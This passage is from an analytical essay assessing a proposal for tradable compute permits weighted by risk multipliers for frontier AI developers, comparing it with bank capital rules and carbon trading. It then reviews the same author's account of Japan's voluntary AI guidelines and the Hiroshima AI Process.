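Christoph's main reply to these difficulties is that financial regulators already manage similar ones. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more of it. If the basic requirement is 8%, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 100% needs €8 of shareholders' money, and one with a weight of 20% needs €1.60. Banks try to lower their weights, and regulators try to stop them cheating. Christoph concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all".

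That is a good argument for carbon, because even an underpriced permit gives companies some reason to pollute less. Risk weights, however, can make things worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators gave low weights to mortgage securities with top credit ratings. Banks bought large amounts of them, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. A bad multiplier could likewise make permits cheaper for a dangerous AI system than for a safe one.

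Bank regulators can at least check their weights against decades of data on unpaid loans, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Ball points out that researchers still don't fully understand how AI systems work and can't reliably predict what they will do. Regulators also tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. Even *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which makes the same comparison with banks, attaches a margin of error to its risk scores. In the invented example, if evaluators could only place B's multiplier between 1 and 1.5, its bill could be anywhere from $80 million to $120 million, a $40 million range that is twice what B saved by improving its safeguards.

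The timing is also awkward, because developers need permits before a run starts, but evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Evaluators could judge the developer's safeguards and previous models, then correct the bill after testing the new model. Christoph doesn't say when the multiplier would be set or who would pay the evaluators. Who pays matters because the companies that issued the mortgage securities also paid the agencies that rated them.

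The market may also have too few buyers. The EU's carbon market covers thousands of power stations and factories, while Belfield expects international governance of frontier AI to focus on 5 to 10 companies. In a market that small, a rich developer could push up the price or buy spare permits to keep them from its rivals. Christoph worries that frontier AI is already concentrated in a handful of firms, so his scheme would need a limit on how many permits one company could hold.

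Permits have an advantage over a simple tax on compute because a cap limits the total however dangerous developers believe AI is. Gan cites work showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the danger, presumably because a developer that sees little danger will pay the tax and carry on. The most promising version of Christoph's scheme would keep the cap's advantage by starting with cautious multipliers, a high minimum and frequent cuts to the cap. This market would be less flexible than the one he describes, but it would depend less on evaluations that nobody can yet do well.

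### Japan and voluntary rules

In his June 2026 essay *Regulating artificial intelligence*, Christoph argued for much looser regulation. He wrote it for the Fondation France-Asie, which promotes ties between France and Asia, to explain Japan's approach. Japanese ministries publish AI guidelines that are not legally binding, but a company that ignores them may face pressure from officials, find it harder to win public contracts and lose its customers' trust.

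Christoph calls this a coherent strategy. Detailed laws can set categories that are out of date before the laws take effect, while ministries can revise guidelines as the technology changes. Japan also has an ageing population and too few workers in healthcare, transport, farming and construction. Its government has decided that adopting AI too slowly would be worse than the risks of adopting it.

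Christoph contradicts himself about Japanese law in the essay. He first writes that Japan "has no horizontal legislation dedicated to AI", meaning no AI law that applies across the economy. He later describes such a law, which parliament passed in May 2025. The act creates a central AI body in the Cabinet and sets out principles, but has no detailed obligations or fines. He probably meant that Japan has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, which would be correct.

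He is more critical of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched when it chaired the G7 in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but the code is voluntary and includes no way to verify or enforce compliance. Christoph reports that large companies' commitment to it has been uneven because they have no concrete incentive to follow it.

Permits would provide that incentive, but they require the binding limits and penalties that Japan has avoided. The two approaches could still work together if Parliament required developers to hold permits and ministries used guidelines to keep the evaluation methods current. Christoph doesn't propose this combination, although it would address his fear of outdated rules.

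Christoph suggests that France and Japan explore compute markets modelled on carbon trading. A market limited to those two countries would have few buyers because, as he notes, the computing capacity for advanced AI is mostly under American control. France and Japan could do more by working out how to audit compute and recognise each other's results. Christoph already wants their regulators to consider accepting each other's AI assessments, and he cites the 2019 data protection arrangement between the EU and Japan as a model. Japan also has important companies in the chip supply chain, which could give it some influence over a wider scheme.

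Christoph may have developed his proposal elsewhere. Globethics reports that he has also written for Lawfare, Tech Policy Press (a site about technology and democracy) and *Information Polity* (a journal on digital government), but gives no titles. His author's notes at Lawfare and Tech Policy Press list mechanism design for AI oversight among his subjects but don't describe an argument, so it is unclear whether he has answered any of these objections in more detail.
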